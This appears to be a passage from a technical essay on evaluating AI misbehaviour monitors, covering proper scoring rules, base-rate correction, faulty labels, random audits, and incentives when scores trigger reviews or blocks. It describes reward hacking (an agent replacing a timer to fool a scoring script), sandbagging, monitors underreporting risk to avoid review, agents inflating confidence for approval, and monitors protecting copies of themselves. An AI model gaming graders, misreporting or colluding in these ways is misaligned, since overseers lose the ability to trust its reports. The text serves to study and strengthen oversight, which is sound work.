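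Monitors rarely get comparable feedback, because misbehaviour is rare and confirming it takes work. Bickel and Kim left out any probability that the Weather Channel had used fewer than 40 times. They chose 40 because their statistical approximation works well when N × p(1 − p) is above 10, where p is the forecast probability and N is the number of times it was used. At p = 0.5, that means N must be above 40. For a monitor, the same condition requires about 260 transcripts scored at 0.04, or about 10,000 scored at 0.001. A team can still draw a reliability diagram for a monitor's low scores, but collecting enough transcripts may take months, and the developer may have replaced the agent by then.

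Weather is also public, so outsiders can check forecasts against it. Bickel and Kim compared the Weather Channel's forecasts with government records, copying the forecasts from its website every day because the company kept no archive. Outsiders usually can't see a monitor's scores or the transcripts it scored. Developers can make a later audit possible by storing every score when the monitor produces it, along with the monitor's version, and by letting auditors choose which transcripts to examine.

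Finley had more than 800 reporting stations but admitted that they were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Labels for agent transcripts are even less certain than these public records. To deal with doubtful cases, the meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued in 1889 that forecasters should state exactly how much latitude they allow in judging a forecast, so that personal bias can't affect the result. For monitors, this means defining misbehaviour before anyone looks at the scores.

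The biggest difference is that rain doesn't respond to forecasts, whereas an agent that can learn about its monitor may change how it misbehaves. A good calibration record from last month is therefore weaker evidence for a monitor than for a rain forecast. People also respond to alarms by stopping the agent. Evaluators can partly solve this by scoring a monitor on whether the transcript already contained misbehaviour when the alarm came, instead of on whether harm followed. Similarly, sandbags might have saved Grand Forks, but they would hardly have made a 35% chance of water above 52 feet a worse forecast, because the river's height could still be measured.

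Proper scores keep their guarantee in all these conditions, provided the evaluator has correct labels for a fair sample of transcripts. Climatology is a less suitable reference for monitors than for weather forecasts, because the frequency of rain in a given place changes slowly, while the base rate of misbehaviour may jump when a developer releases a new model. This is another reason to use a cheap monitor as the reference and run it on the same transcripts, so that any change in the agent affects both monitors.

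## Test sets, base rates and labels

A proper score rewards the true probability only for the transcripts and labels used to compute it. Evaluators often build test sets in which about half of the transcripts contain misbehaviour, because a sample of real traffic would contain too few cases. The labels may be wrong, or may exist only for the transcripts somebody chose to read. A monitor can therefore get the best score on the test set with probabilities that are wrong for real traffic.

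### Correcting for the base rate

The likelihood ratio L of a group is the share of all misbehaving transcripts that fall in it, divided by the share of all innocent transcripts that do. Group A in the running example has 9 of the 100 misbehaving transcripts and 8,991 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so its ratio is 0.09/0.908 = 0.099. The ratio is 4.125 for group B and 121 for group C.

If π is the base rate, misbehaving and innocent transcripts come in the proportion π to 1 − π. Within a group, that proportion is multiplied by L:

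odds of misbehaviour in the group = L × π/(1 − π).

A change in the base rate affects only the last factor. To convert a test-set probability into one for real use, turn it into odds and multiply by

[π/(1 − π) in use] / [π/(1 − π) in the test].

In a balanced test, π/(1 − π) is 1, so the odds equal L and the honest reports, L/(1 + L), are 0.09, 0.80 and 0.99. These are the inflated monitor's scores, so its scores were honest for a balanced test but not for the population it was meant to monitor.

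It also scores much better on a balanced test, with a Brier score of 0.078. The monitor calibrated for real traffic gets 0.267 on that test, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

Balanced tests are still useful because they estimate the detection rate much more precisely. With 1,000 transcripts, half of them misbehaving, an estimated detection rate of 55% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If only the natural 1% were misbehaving, the standard error would be about 16 points. An evaluator can keep the balanced test and correct the scoring by weighting each misbehaving transcript by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each innocent one by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Weighting by outcome normally makes a proper score improper, but here the weights undo the distortion from oversampling misbehaviour. The expected Brier scores return to 0.0068 for the honest monitor and 0.0679 for the inflated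 one.

The base-rate correction can still fail when a group contains very few innocent transcripts. Of 500 innocent transcripts, only 2.3 on average fall in group C, and about one test set in ten has no innocent transcripts in that group. The estimated probability of guilt in group C is then 100%, and the correction cannot change it, because multiplying infinite odds by a finite factor leaves them infinite.

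The correction also needs a figure for the base rate in use, and the answers depend heavily on it:

| Base rate in use | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 4% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 18% | 86% |

If a missed case is as bad as 50 reviews, group B is worth reading only when the base rate is above 0.49%.

A team can estimate the base rate without reading a single transcript. If a monitor has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of traffic it flags is s = πd + (1 − π)f, and therefore

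π = (s − f)/(d − f).

A monitor that flags only group C has d = 55% and f = 0.45%. If it flags 1% of real traffic, the estimate is 1%.

### When the correction fails

Both formulas assume that only the proportions of misbehaving and innocent transcripts may differ between the test set and deployment. Within each class, the scores must have the same distribution in both.

New kinds of innocent traffic can make this assumption false, just as they can make thresholds unreliable. If the false-alarm rate for group C doubles to 0.91% while misbehaviour stays the same, the monitor flags 1.45% of traffic and the formula gives a base rate of 1.8% instead of 1%. A team that trusted that figure would raise its estimate of the danger in every group, although only the number of false alarms has changed.

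Misbehaving transcripts are harder to get right because testers usually have to produce them. Suppose an agent instructed to misbehave produces bad transcripts that fall 9%, 36% and 55% in groups A, B and C, but real misbehaviour is subtler and the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. At a base rate of 1%, the true probabilities of misbehaviour in the three groups are then 0.55%, 4.4% and 18%. The corrected monitor still reports 0.1%, 4% and 55%, which is too low for group A and too high for group C. Raising the assumed base rate would reduce the error for A but increase it for C. Reviewers who read only groups B and C would miss 50 cases instead of the 9 expected from the test set.

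A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how testers produce these transcripts. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), AISI found miss rates from under 1% to 23% for a single monitor.

### What wrong labels reward

Suppose reviewers wrongly label a share a of innocent transcripts as misbehaving, and overlook a share b of the misbehaving ones. A transcript with true risk p gets a positive label with probability

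p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

A strictly proper score computed on reviewers' labels rewards a monitor for reporting the probability of a positive label instead of the probability of misbehaviour. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 2% of harmless transcripts and miss 20% of those with misbehaviour. If the true risk is 1%, the best report is 0.8% + 1.98%, or about 2.8%. In 10,000 such transcripts, reviewers would give 278 positive labels on average, and 198 of them would be wrong.

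In the running example, the reports that best fit these labels are 2.1% for group A, 5.1% for B and 45% for C. Their order is still correct, as it is whenever a + b is below 1. But group A has moved from 0.1% to just above the review threshold of 2%, so a team that used these reports without correcting them would read all 10,000 transcripts.

The table compares a monitor that gives these label-fitted reports with two familiar ones. Lower is better throughout.

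| Monitor | Brier, correct labels | Brier, faulty labels | Log score, correct labels | Log score, faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0068 | 0.0256 | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Label-fitted | 0.0073 | 0.0252 | 0.045 | 0.116 |
| Constant (0.01) | 0.0099 | 0.0273 | 0.056 | 0.138 |

With faulty labels, the log score ranks the honest monitor below the one that gives every transcript the same number. The honest monitor gives each transcript in group A a probability of 0.001, so each false positive label there adds a penalty of −ln 0.001 = 6.9. The log score's sensitivity to small probabilities helps with rare misbehaviour only if false positive labels are much rarer than the misbehaviour. With the same faulty labels, the Brier score still ranks the honest monitor above the constant one.

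If the error rates are known, solving the formula for p gives

p = (r − a)/(1 − a − b),

where r is the label-fitted report. For low scores this is fragile. If the evaluator believes a is 1.9% when it is 2%, the corrected figure for group A is 0.23%, more than twice the truth. If the evaluator believes it is 2.1%, the corrected probability is negative. Spending money on better labels for apparent positives is usually safer than correcting for bad ones afterwards.

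The formula also assumes that reviewers make mistakes equally often on all transcripts of a class. But reviewers are more likely to overlook subtle sabotage than crude sabotage. If they overlooked all 36 cases in group B and made no other mistakes, a monitor would get its best score by reporting 0 for that group. The same could happen if a language model supplied the labels and missed the same kinds of sabotage as the monitor. Having experts check the labels doesn't fully solve the problem, because the experts may be wrong too, as *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) acknowledges about its own method of auditing labels.

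### MALT, a labelled set of agent transcripts

METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in 2025 because it had no reliable labels for testing its own monitors. The dataset has 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. METR was mainly looking for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

| Part of MALT | Runs |
|---|---|
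| Reviewed, with a labelled behaviour | 1,676 |
| Reviewed and benign | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

METR prompted most of the labelled behaviour. In 1,505 runs, it instructed the agent to sabotage the task, refuse it selectively or do something similar, then had a language model remove mentions of those instructions from the agent's reasoning. Only 103 runs contain unprompted reward hacking. METR found no unprompted examples of most kinds of sandbagging, including the most severe.

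METR expects about 6% of the labels in the unreviewed part to be wrong. All of those runs are labelled benign, so a wrong label means that misbehaviour was overlooked, which would be the case in about 490 runs. A perfect monitor would flag these runs, but an evaluator who trusted the labels would count them as false alarms, at a rate of about 6%. That is above the roughly 5% that METR estimated its staff could handle during an evaluation. METR avoided the problem by reporting monitor results only on the reviewed runs.

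On those transcripts, the best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Their alarms are far more likely to be correct on this set of transcripts than they would be in ordinary use. The set has about 1,500 sandbagging runs and 1,014 benign ones, so those rates imply that about 96% of sandbagging alarms are correct. If 1% of runs contained sandbagging and both rates stayed the same, 14% of the alarms would be correct.

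The rates might well change. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious, and that an agent with a real motive could be much harder to catch. It also cautions against treating the label frequencies as a base rate. It found the unprompted cases by investigating anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. A reward hack that got an ordinary score and used none of those words was less likely to enter the dataset, and may also be harder for a monitor to spot.

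MALT's monitors gave scores from 0 to 10 but rarely gave anything in between, which METR lists as a failure of calibration. The base-rate correction can't repair this if the evaluator reads 0 and 10 as probabilities of 0 and 1, because those probabilities stay the same at any base rate. In one run, the agent had to make a program faster and instead replaced the timer, so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run a 0 and described the improvements as legitimate.

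The meaning of a monitor's probabilities also depends on what the labels cover. MALT counts even failed attempts as positive, and one of its labels is for agents that give up with ample resources left. METR notes that a model may do such things for entirely harmless reasons. A monitor trained on that label would learn the probability that an agent gives up, which could be far higher than the probability that it is sandbagging.

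### Transcripts that nobody reads

In everyday use, most labels come from reviewers reading the transcripts that the monitor flags, and nobody learns what the others contained. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates this selective labels problem with bail decisions. A court that keeps someone in jail never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released, so an accuracy figure based on known outcomes can be too high.

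Suppose the monitor flags only group C. Reviewers confirm misbehaviour in 55 of the group's 100 transcripts, so the team knows the monitor's precision but has no evidence about the 45 cases in groups A and B. If the team computes a proper score from the reviewed transcripts alone, the monitor's reports for the other 9,900 don't affect the score. It would be the same whether the monitor reported 0.001 or 0.4 for group A.

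Labelling the unread transcripts as free of misbehaviour is worse. A monitor that reports 0 for groups A and B then beats the honest monitor on both scores, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against 0.0026 and a log score of 0.007 against 0.011 (lower is better). The log score's infinite penalty for a wrong report of 0 never applies, because nobody sees the misbehaviour in those groups.

Researchers outside AI safety also commonly check only the flagged records when AI models label their data, according to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026). The paper recommends reading all the flagged and ambiguous records, every record where another data field conflicts with the AI's label, and a random sample of the rest.

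### Random audits

A random sample works because each reviewed transcript can stand in for the ones nobody read. Let hᵢ be the chance that reviewers read transcript i, which is 1 if the monitor flags it and, say, 5% if not. Give each transcript they read a weight of 1/hᵢ. The estimated number of misbehaving transcripts is then

Σ yᵢ/hᵢ, summed over the transcripts reviewers read.

A misbehaving transcript adds 1/hᵢ with probability hᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. The same weights give an unbiased estimate of the Brier score over all N transcripts:

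(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)²/hᵢ.

On average, this equals the score the team would have computed by reading every transcript, so the incentive for honest reports extends to the unflagged ones. The chance of auditing a transcript may depend on the monitor's score, but it must be known and above zero for every transcript.

The estimate of missed cases is unbiased but very noisy. A 5% audit of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts means 495 reviews, which find 2.25 of the 45 missed cases on average. Each case found counts as 20. The variance per missed case is (1 − h)/h = 19, so the standard error is the square root of 45 × 19, or about 29 cases. About one audit in ten finds no missed cases, which puts the estimated detection rate at 100% when the true rate is 55%. The estimate is 73% if the audit finds one case and 48% if it finds three.

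Reading a larger share of the suspicious transcripts makes the estimate more precise. If reviewers read 20% of group B and 3.5% of group A, the number of reviews is still 495, but the standard error falls to about 20. The weights are essential here because such an audit finds about 7.5 cases, or 1.5% of the transcripts reviewed, while the true rate among unflagged transcripts is 0.45%. More reviews at the same sampling rates would not bring the unweighted figure closer to the truth. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves more generally that, in audits that depend on an automated score, simple estimates that ignore how the audit chose its cases can stay wrong however many cases people check.

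The number of records an audit needs depends on the question and on the errors in the labels. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, 350 job postings were enough to determine which kind of labelling error did more harm in one AI model's labels. In another test, a pilot of 400 records found only four misses, and the procedure returned no verdict. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so they may not be valid if a team stops when the numbers look good. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* instead uses confidence sequences, which remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

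False positive labels are especially damaging in an audit because the weights multiply them along with the real cases. If reviewers wrongly call 2% of innocent transcripts misbehaviour and overlook 20% of real cases, the 5% audit yields about ten false cases and two real ones. The team would then estimate 233 missed cases instead of 45. Only the dozen or so transcripts labelled as misbehaviour need a second reading. Rereading them removes most of the false cases if the mistakes were careless, but not if the definition of misbehaviour is unclear.

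Teams can also adjust the review threshold as audit results come in. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, study a rule that sends every doubtful decision by an AI system to an expert and spot-checks the rest with a small probability. The rule becomes much stricter when a spot check finds an error, and slightly looser when the expert finds one among the doubtful decisions. If the expert is always right, the share of errors that escape review settles at a target the team has chosen, whatever the data or the quality of the scores.

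The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The share that escapes can differ from the target by up to

(1/η + 1/γ)/n,

where n is the expected number of errors and η is the size of each adjustment. With 5% spot checks, 1/γ is 20. After 100 cases of misbehaviour this term alone allows a gap of 20 percentage points, and getting it down to one point takes 2,000 cases, or 200,000 transcripts at a base rate of 1%. In the safety tests that Gibbs and colleagues ran, 21% and 30% of the responses were unsafe, so errors were plentiful. For rarer errors they offer a limit on unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. That guarantee tightens much faster, but at a base rate of 1% a team could meet a limit of 1% by reading nothing.

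OpenAI says its evaluations of its monitoring system include red-teaming, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed, and simulated attacks may not resemble real ones. An audit of current traffic avoids both problems if it includes a random sample of the transcripts that raised no alarm.

A team can have enough information to act even if an audit finds nothing. In the example, the 55 confirmed cases in group C mean the base rate is at least 0.55%. Group B is worth reading whenever the base rate is above 0.49%, so the team should start reading it, as long as the likelihood ratios from the test set hold for real traffic.

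## When the score also triggers a decision

Under a proper scoring rule, a monitor does best by reporting the true probability only if its report doesn't affect its reward in any other way. In use, a high score alerts a reviewer or blocks an action, and a low score lets the agent continue. If training also rewards one of these outcomes, perhaps because the developer wants fewer reviews, the monitor may earn more reward by reporting a different probability.

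### A bonus for avoiding review

Suppose a team wants to review every transcript whose risk is above 0.10, so reviewers read each one the monitor scores above 0.10. The developer grades the monitor by the Brier score and adds a bonus of 0.0025 for each transcript that goes unreviewed because it scored 0.10 or less. Assume the developer eventually learns every outcome, even for unreviewed transcripts.

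Reporting r when the true probability is p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. For a transcript with a risk of 0.12, reporting 0.10 adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty but brings a gain of 0.0025. Underreporting is worthwhile until (p − 0.10)² reaches 0.0025, at p = 0.15. Every transcript with a risk between 0.10 and 0.15 therefore gets a score of exactly 0.10 and is not reviewed.

The team can fix the sorting by moving the cut-off for review, and with it the bonus, to 0.05:

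| True risk | Report, cut-off 0.10 | Reviewed? | Report, cut-off 0.05 | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.03 | No | 0.03 | No |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | No | 0.05 | No |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | No | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |

Reviewers now read exactly the transcripts with a risk above 0.10, as the team wanted. But transcripts with a risk between 0.05 and 0.10 all get a false score of 0.05.

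### Why useful approval rules distort reports

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) introduces the general problem through the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so gains from predicting rain. Boutilier's remedy is a payment that cancels this interest. If the indoor booking is worth $50 to the forecaster, the mayor pays the forecaster $50 whenever the ceremony is held in the park, so that only the accuracy payment depends on the forecast. In the monitor example, the developer could give the 0.0025 bonus whether or not a review follows, or drop it.

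Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, ask what happens if the overseer can't make such a payment and can choose only the approval rule. An AI agent reports a probability r that its action will succeed, and the overseer approves the action with probability q(r). If the true probability is p and accuracy counts by the Brier score, the agent maximises

γq(r) − β(r − p)²,

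where γ is the value of approval to the agent and β is the weight on accuracy. Close to the truth, a small lie costs very little, because the cost is the square of the error. The gain in approval is roughly proportional to the error, so a small enough lie pays wherever q has a slope. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = p + γq′(r)/(2β).

An affine rule, whose graph is a straight line, has the same slope everywhere, so it shifts all reports by the same amount, except near 0 and 1. A reader who knows the shift can subtract it. But an affine rule sorts actions badly, because the overseer wants to approve every action above some break-even probability and none below it, and a straight line changes the chance of approval only gradually. Sorting requires a step or a bend. Agents with different chances of success then inflate their reports by different amounts, and some end up giving the same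 report, so nobody can recover their true chances from it. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the overseer's best rule is not affine. An overseer who chooses the best rule for decisions therefore gives the agent a reason to misreport.

The false reports need not spoil the decisions. Under the Brier score, the overseer should set the cut-off at

break-even probability + √(γ/β).

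In the paper's example, the break-even probability is 0.4 and γ/β is 0.09, so the cut-off is 0.7. Agents with a chance of success between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7 and get approval, while those below 0.4 would lose more expected score by lying than approval is worth to them. The monitor example uses the same calculation in reverse, because the monitor gains by reporting a low number. For other strictly proper scores, the right cut-off is the report at which an agent at the break-even probability would lose exactly as much expected score by lying as approval is worth.

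In the same example, the sorting would still be perfect if the chance of approval rose gradually from 0 to 1 between reports of 0.4 and 0.7, following (r − 0.4)²/0.09, instead of jumping at a cut-off.

The overseer needs to know γ/β, but not how common each level of risk is. If the bonus in the monitor example were really 0.005, the cut-off of 0.05 would let through risks up to 0.12 instead of 0.10. The analysis also assumes a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, so the overseer has no later chance to punish exaggeration.

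For rare misbehaviour, the shifted cut-off can fall below zero. If a missed case is as bad as 50 reviews, the team wants to review everything with a risk above 0.02, and subtracting 0.05 gives a negative number. Even reporting 0 for a 4% risk worsens the expected score by only 0.0016, less than the bonus, so group B in the running example would escape review at any cut-off. Giving accuracy 25 times the weight would allow a cut-off of 0.01. The log score always allows a cut-off above zero, because its penalty for a wrong report of 0 is infinite. With the log score and the original bonus, a cut-off of about 0.0116 would sort cases correctly.

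Lovén and Tarkoma consider inflated reports harmless if they are used only for the approval decision. The inflation becomes harmful when someone else acts on the number, averages it with others or puts a price on it. A monitor's scores usually have further uses, such as deciding what to read first or estimating how much misbehaviour there is. If the team later wanted to reread old transcripts with a risk above 0.07, it couldn't identify them from the stored scores of 0.05.

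### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, apply the same idea to agents that choose both an action and a stated confidence. They prove that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and still get approval. The proof assumes that the agent knows its chance of success, that the overseer doesn't, and that on some tasks the most useful action's chance of success is below the approval threshold.

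Much of this follows directly from the assumptions. If the best action has a 50% chance of success and the threshold is 70%, an honest agent won't get approval for it. The result about incentives is more informative. With a sharp threshold, the agent inflates its confidence whenever the reward for approval exceeds the accuracy weight times (threshold − p)². A small reward therefore affects only tasks just below the threshold.

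The impossibility also depends on a strict definition of calibration, under which every report must equal the true probability. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of tasks overall and always reports 75%. It is calibrated in the ordinary sense, always clears a 70% threshold and can always choose the best action. Like the constant monitor, it does this by withholding what it knows about individual cases. Training might also fail to find the dishonest optimum. With a sharp threshold, inflating a report slightly brings no benefit unless the report reaches the threshold, so training that starts from honest reports and improves by small steps can keep producing honest reports.

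Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive with the small model Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. The model produced up to 32 answers to each task, and its confidence in an answer was the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens. A program with access to the correct answers then selected the model's answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for confidence above the threshold. The experiment covered 540 combinations of answer count, bonus size, threshold and random seed.

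With 32 answers to choose from, the largest bonus raised the Brier loss by 41.2% compared with no bonus. On tasks where the model's success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence no more than 0.1 above the threshold, compared with 18.6% without selection. When there was no bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the Brier loss. The main patterns also appeared with two other models, Gemma 2 and Yi, each with 9 billion parameters.

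This confirms that the payoff favours reports just above the threshold, but it doesn't show that models learn to give them. The program did all the optimising, the model's weights never changed, and even the smallest bonus was large enough to justify inflating a report by 0.5. An earlier attempt to use the confidence the model stated in words failed for a different reason. The model stated a confidence of 1.0 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, whether or not they were correct.

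None of the selected answers came from a misbehaviour monitor, so the claim that monitors would adjust their scores to avoid reviews is still theoretical. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on models that favour their graders provides some indirect evidence. Lovén and colleagues also cite a finding by Tian and colleagues that training on human preferences makes language models less calibrated. But they point out that this kind of training doesn't reward calibration, so the finding doesn't test a conflict between accuracy and approval.

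### Alarms that prevent what they predict

An alarm can also change the outcome that the evaluator later compares with the score. Suppose a system blocks every action that scores 0.20 or more, and the evaluator records only whether misbehaviour took place. Blocked actions then always count as innocent. If an action has a 90% chance of being sabotage and the monitor reports 0.90, the system blocks it and the Brier penalty is 0.81. A report of 0.20 also blocks the action, but the penalty is only 0.04.

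A report of 0.20 is also best for an action with a 5% risk. If the monitor honestly reports 0.05, the action goes through and the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If it reports 0.20, the penalty is again 0.04. Every action with a risk above about 4.2% therefore gets a score of 0.20, so the system blocks many actions it should allow, and reviewers can't tell them from near-certain sabotage.

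*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast performative if it affects the event it predicts. It defines a report as honest if it equals the probability the forecaster gives the event after making that report. No report on the 90% action can be honest in this sense, because any score below 0.20 leaves the risk at 90% and any higher score reduces it to zero.

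Oesterheld and colleagues prove that even when an honest report exists, under fairly mild assumptions the report with the best expected score is almost never honest, unless it is at the edge of the range. With the Brier score, if raising a forecast by 10 percentage points makes the event 2 points more likely, the best forecast can be 10 points away from the probability it brings about.

For yes-or-no events, special scoring rules can make this error as small as desired, provided the forecast's influence is gradual. A system that blocks actions when the forecast passes a threshold doesn't meet this condition, because the forecast's influence jumps at the threshold. The special rules must also weight accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error in general. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative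 Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

A simpler solution for monitors is to change the question and ask for a forecast under each policy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which then prevents the cases. There may be no single correct forecast, but there can be a correct one for each policy, with many cases predicted without distancing and few with it.

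A monitor should likewise estimate the probability that an action would be misbehaviour if no alarm stopped it. This probability doesn't depend on the score, as long as the score affects the outcome only by triggering the alarm. That would no longer hold if the agent could read its own score and change its plan. To label a blocked action, reviewers can read the command the agent tried to run, or engineers can run it in an isolated copy of the system. The 90% action then counts as misbehaviour nine times in ten even though the system blocked it, so 0.90 is again the best report.

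If nobody labels blocked actions, the evaluator can grade the monitor only on the actions it let through. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that only the outcome of the decision actually made can be observed. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which a decision-maker chooses whichever of two options the forecaster rates as more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster that falsely rates the better option at 20% steers the decision-maker to the worse option and gets an expected penalty of 0.19, because that option's outcome is easier to predict. The false 20% is never tested because the better option isn't chosen. A monitor could likewise avoid being graded on uncertain cases by scoring them high enough to block them.

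Decision scoring rules, which grade forecasts that guide a choice, solve this by making the choice partly random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes dividing the score by the probability of the decision taken. If the system lets through a random 5% of the actions it would otherwise block, the evaluator multiplies the penalties on those actions by 20, so blocking a difficult case no longer lowers the expected penalty. But 5% of suspected sabotage would then go ahead, so the method is acceptable only in an isolated system. Labelling blocked actions is safer and wastes less information.

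### Separating the forecast from the decision

Developers can also use separate components to estimate the risk and make the decision. They train and evaluate the first, the monitor, using only a proper scoring rule. The second compares the monitor's estimate with a threshold based on how much reviews cost and how much harm missed cases cause. If either changes, the team adjusts the threshold without changing the monitor.

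Lovén and colleagues analyse this arrangement for agents that need approval. A separate critic supplies the probability of success and gets no reward for approval, so it does best by reporting the probability it believes. The critic must know as much about the action as the agent does, which is a lot to assume of a monitor that can't read the agent's reasoning. Small errors also affect decisions more than the Brier score indicates. Halving the critic's typical error cuts the added Brier loss to a quarter but only halves the number of cases on the wrong side of the threshold.

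Lovén and Tarkoma argue that separation doesn't improve approval decisions if the overseer knows the size of the bonus and can shift the cut-off far enough. Often neither condition holds for monitors of rare misbehaviour, and their scores have other uses, so separation is the better default for these monitors.

The separation has to cover everyone who can change the monitor. If managers replace monitors that cause too many reviews, they are again rewarding low scores. Separation also doesn't solve the problem of alarms that prevent what they predict. A monitor graded only for accuracy would still report 0.20 for the 90% action if blocked actions counted as innocent, so the developer also needs labels for what would have happened without the alarm.

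Oesterheld and colleagues show that the incentive to steer outcomes disappears if training holds the outcomes fixed while it adjusts the forecast. Probes trained on stored transcripts with fixed labels meet this condition. Reinforcement learning on the results of live alarms may not, because it can reward a monitor for changing the outcome as well as for predicting it.

Separation can't remove an interest that the developer didn't create and doesn't know about, such as a monitor's tendency to protect other copies of the same model. Boutilier shows that the possible distortion is still limited if the decision-maker can bound that interest. The limit is tighter if the scoring rule penalises errors most heavily near the decision threshold. A team that reviews everything above 0.02 would therefore put extra weight on errors around 0.02, where a small lie is enough to avoid a review.

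## How the choice of metric shapes the monitors that get built

Separating the forecast from the decision helps only if someone grades the forecast with a proper score, and few researchers do. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. More than half of the papers at these two conferences used it, and AUROC was second. AUROC was the most common metric at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used the log score.

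Many researchers use proper scores such as cross-entropy only for training. Flores and colleagues point out that they often choose the final model by a fixed-threshold metric instead. Accuracy, one such metric, treats a wasted review as being as bad as a missed case, though hardly anyone believes the two are equally bad when the case is sabotage.

### What monitor researchers measure

Researchers who study misbehaviour monitors have similar habits. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of question answering, coding and reasoning. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained probes to recognise when a language model is lying. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that read long transcripts of an agent making bank transfers. The table lists them with two studies from earlier sections.

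| Study | Monitor's output | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | Yes or no | Miss rate and false-alarm rate |
| *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* | 1 to 10 | AUROC |
| METR's monitorability tests | 0 to 1 | Detection at 5% false alarms |
| *Beyond Liars' Bench* | 0 to 1 | AUROC, and detection at a threshold of 0.5 |
| *Paranoid Monitors* | 1 to 5 | Difference between average scores |

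None of the five studies uses a proper scoring rule as a main metric, although METR asked its monitors for a probability. At least three also used test data in which half the cases were bad, which favours inflated probabilities.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable response to the same request. The models' miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed fewer examples tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), which Yang, Hu and colleagues interpret as a tension between safety and usefulness.

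Yes-or-no answers can't show whether two such models differ in ability or only in how readily they raise an alarm. The honest monitor in the running example misses 45% of cases with 0.45% false alarms if it flags only group C, and 9% with 9.2% false alarms if it also flags group B. On a leaderboard, these two settings would look like different monitors. When Yang, Hu and colleagues asked the models to quote evidence for their verdicts, the models missed fewer safety violations but raised far more false alarms, which may also have been a change of threshold. The researchers chose yes-or-no answers to keep the labels unambiguous, and don't suggest that real monitoring has to work this way.

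Yang, Hu and colleagues' training experiments show that a miss rate can mislead when used alone. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on examples of sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's opinion or a planted hint. They then tested it on specification gaming in code, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task. The miss rate fell from 49% to 7%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 35% to 89%. Keeping the original model and flagging a random 83% of the transcripts it passed would have produced the same false-alarm rate and a miss rate of 8%. Fine-tuning therefore did little better than adding alarms at random. The paper reports both rates, so readers can see the problem, but a developer who tracked only the miss rate would have chosen the fine-tuned model.

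A poor choice of test cases can cause as much harm as a poor choice of metric. Fine-tuning one monitor on insecure code removed all its misses on that kind of misbehaviour, with 3% false alarms, but the monitor missed 86% of the specification gaming in code.

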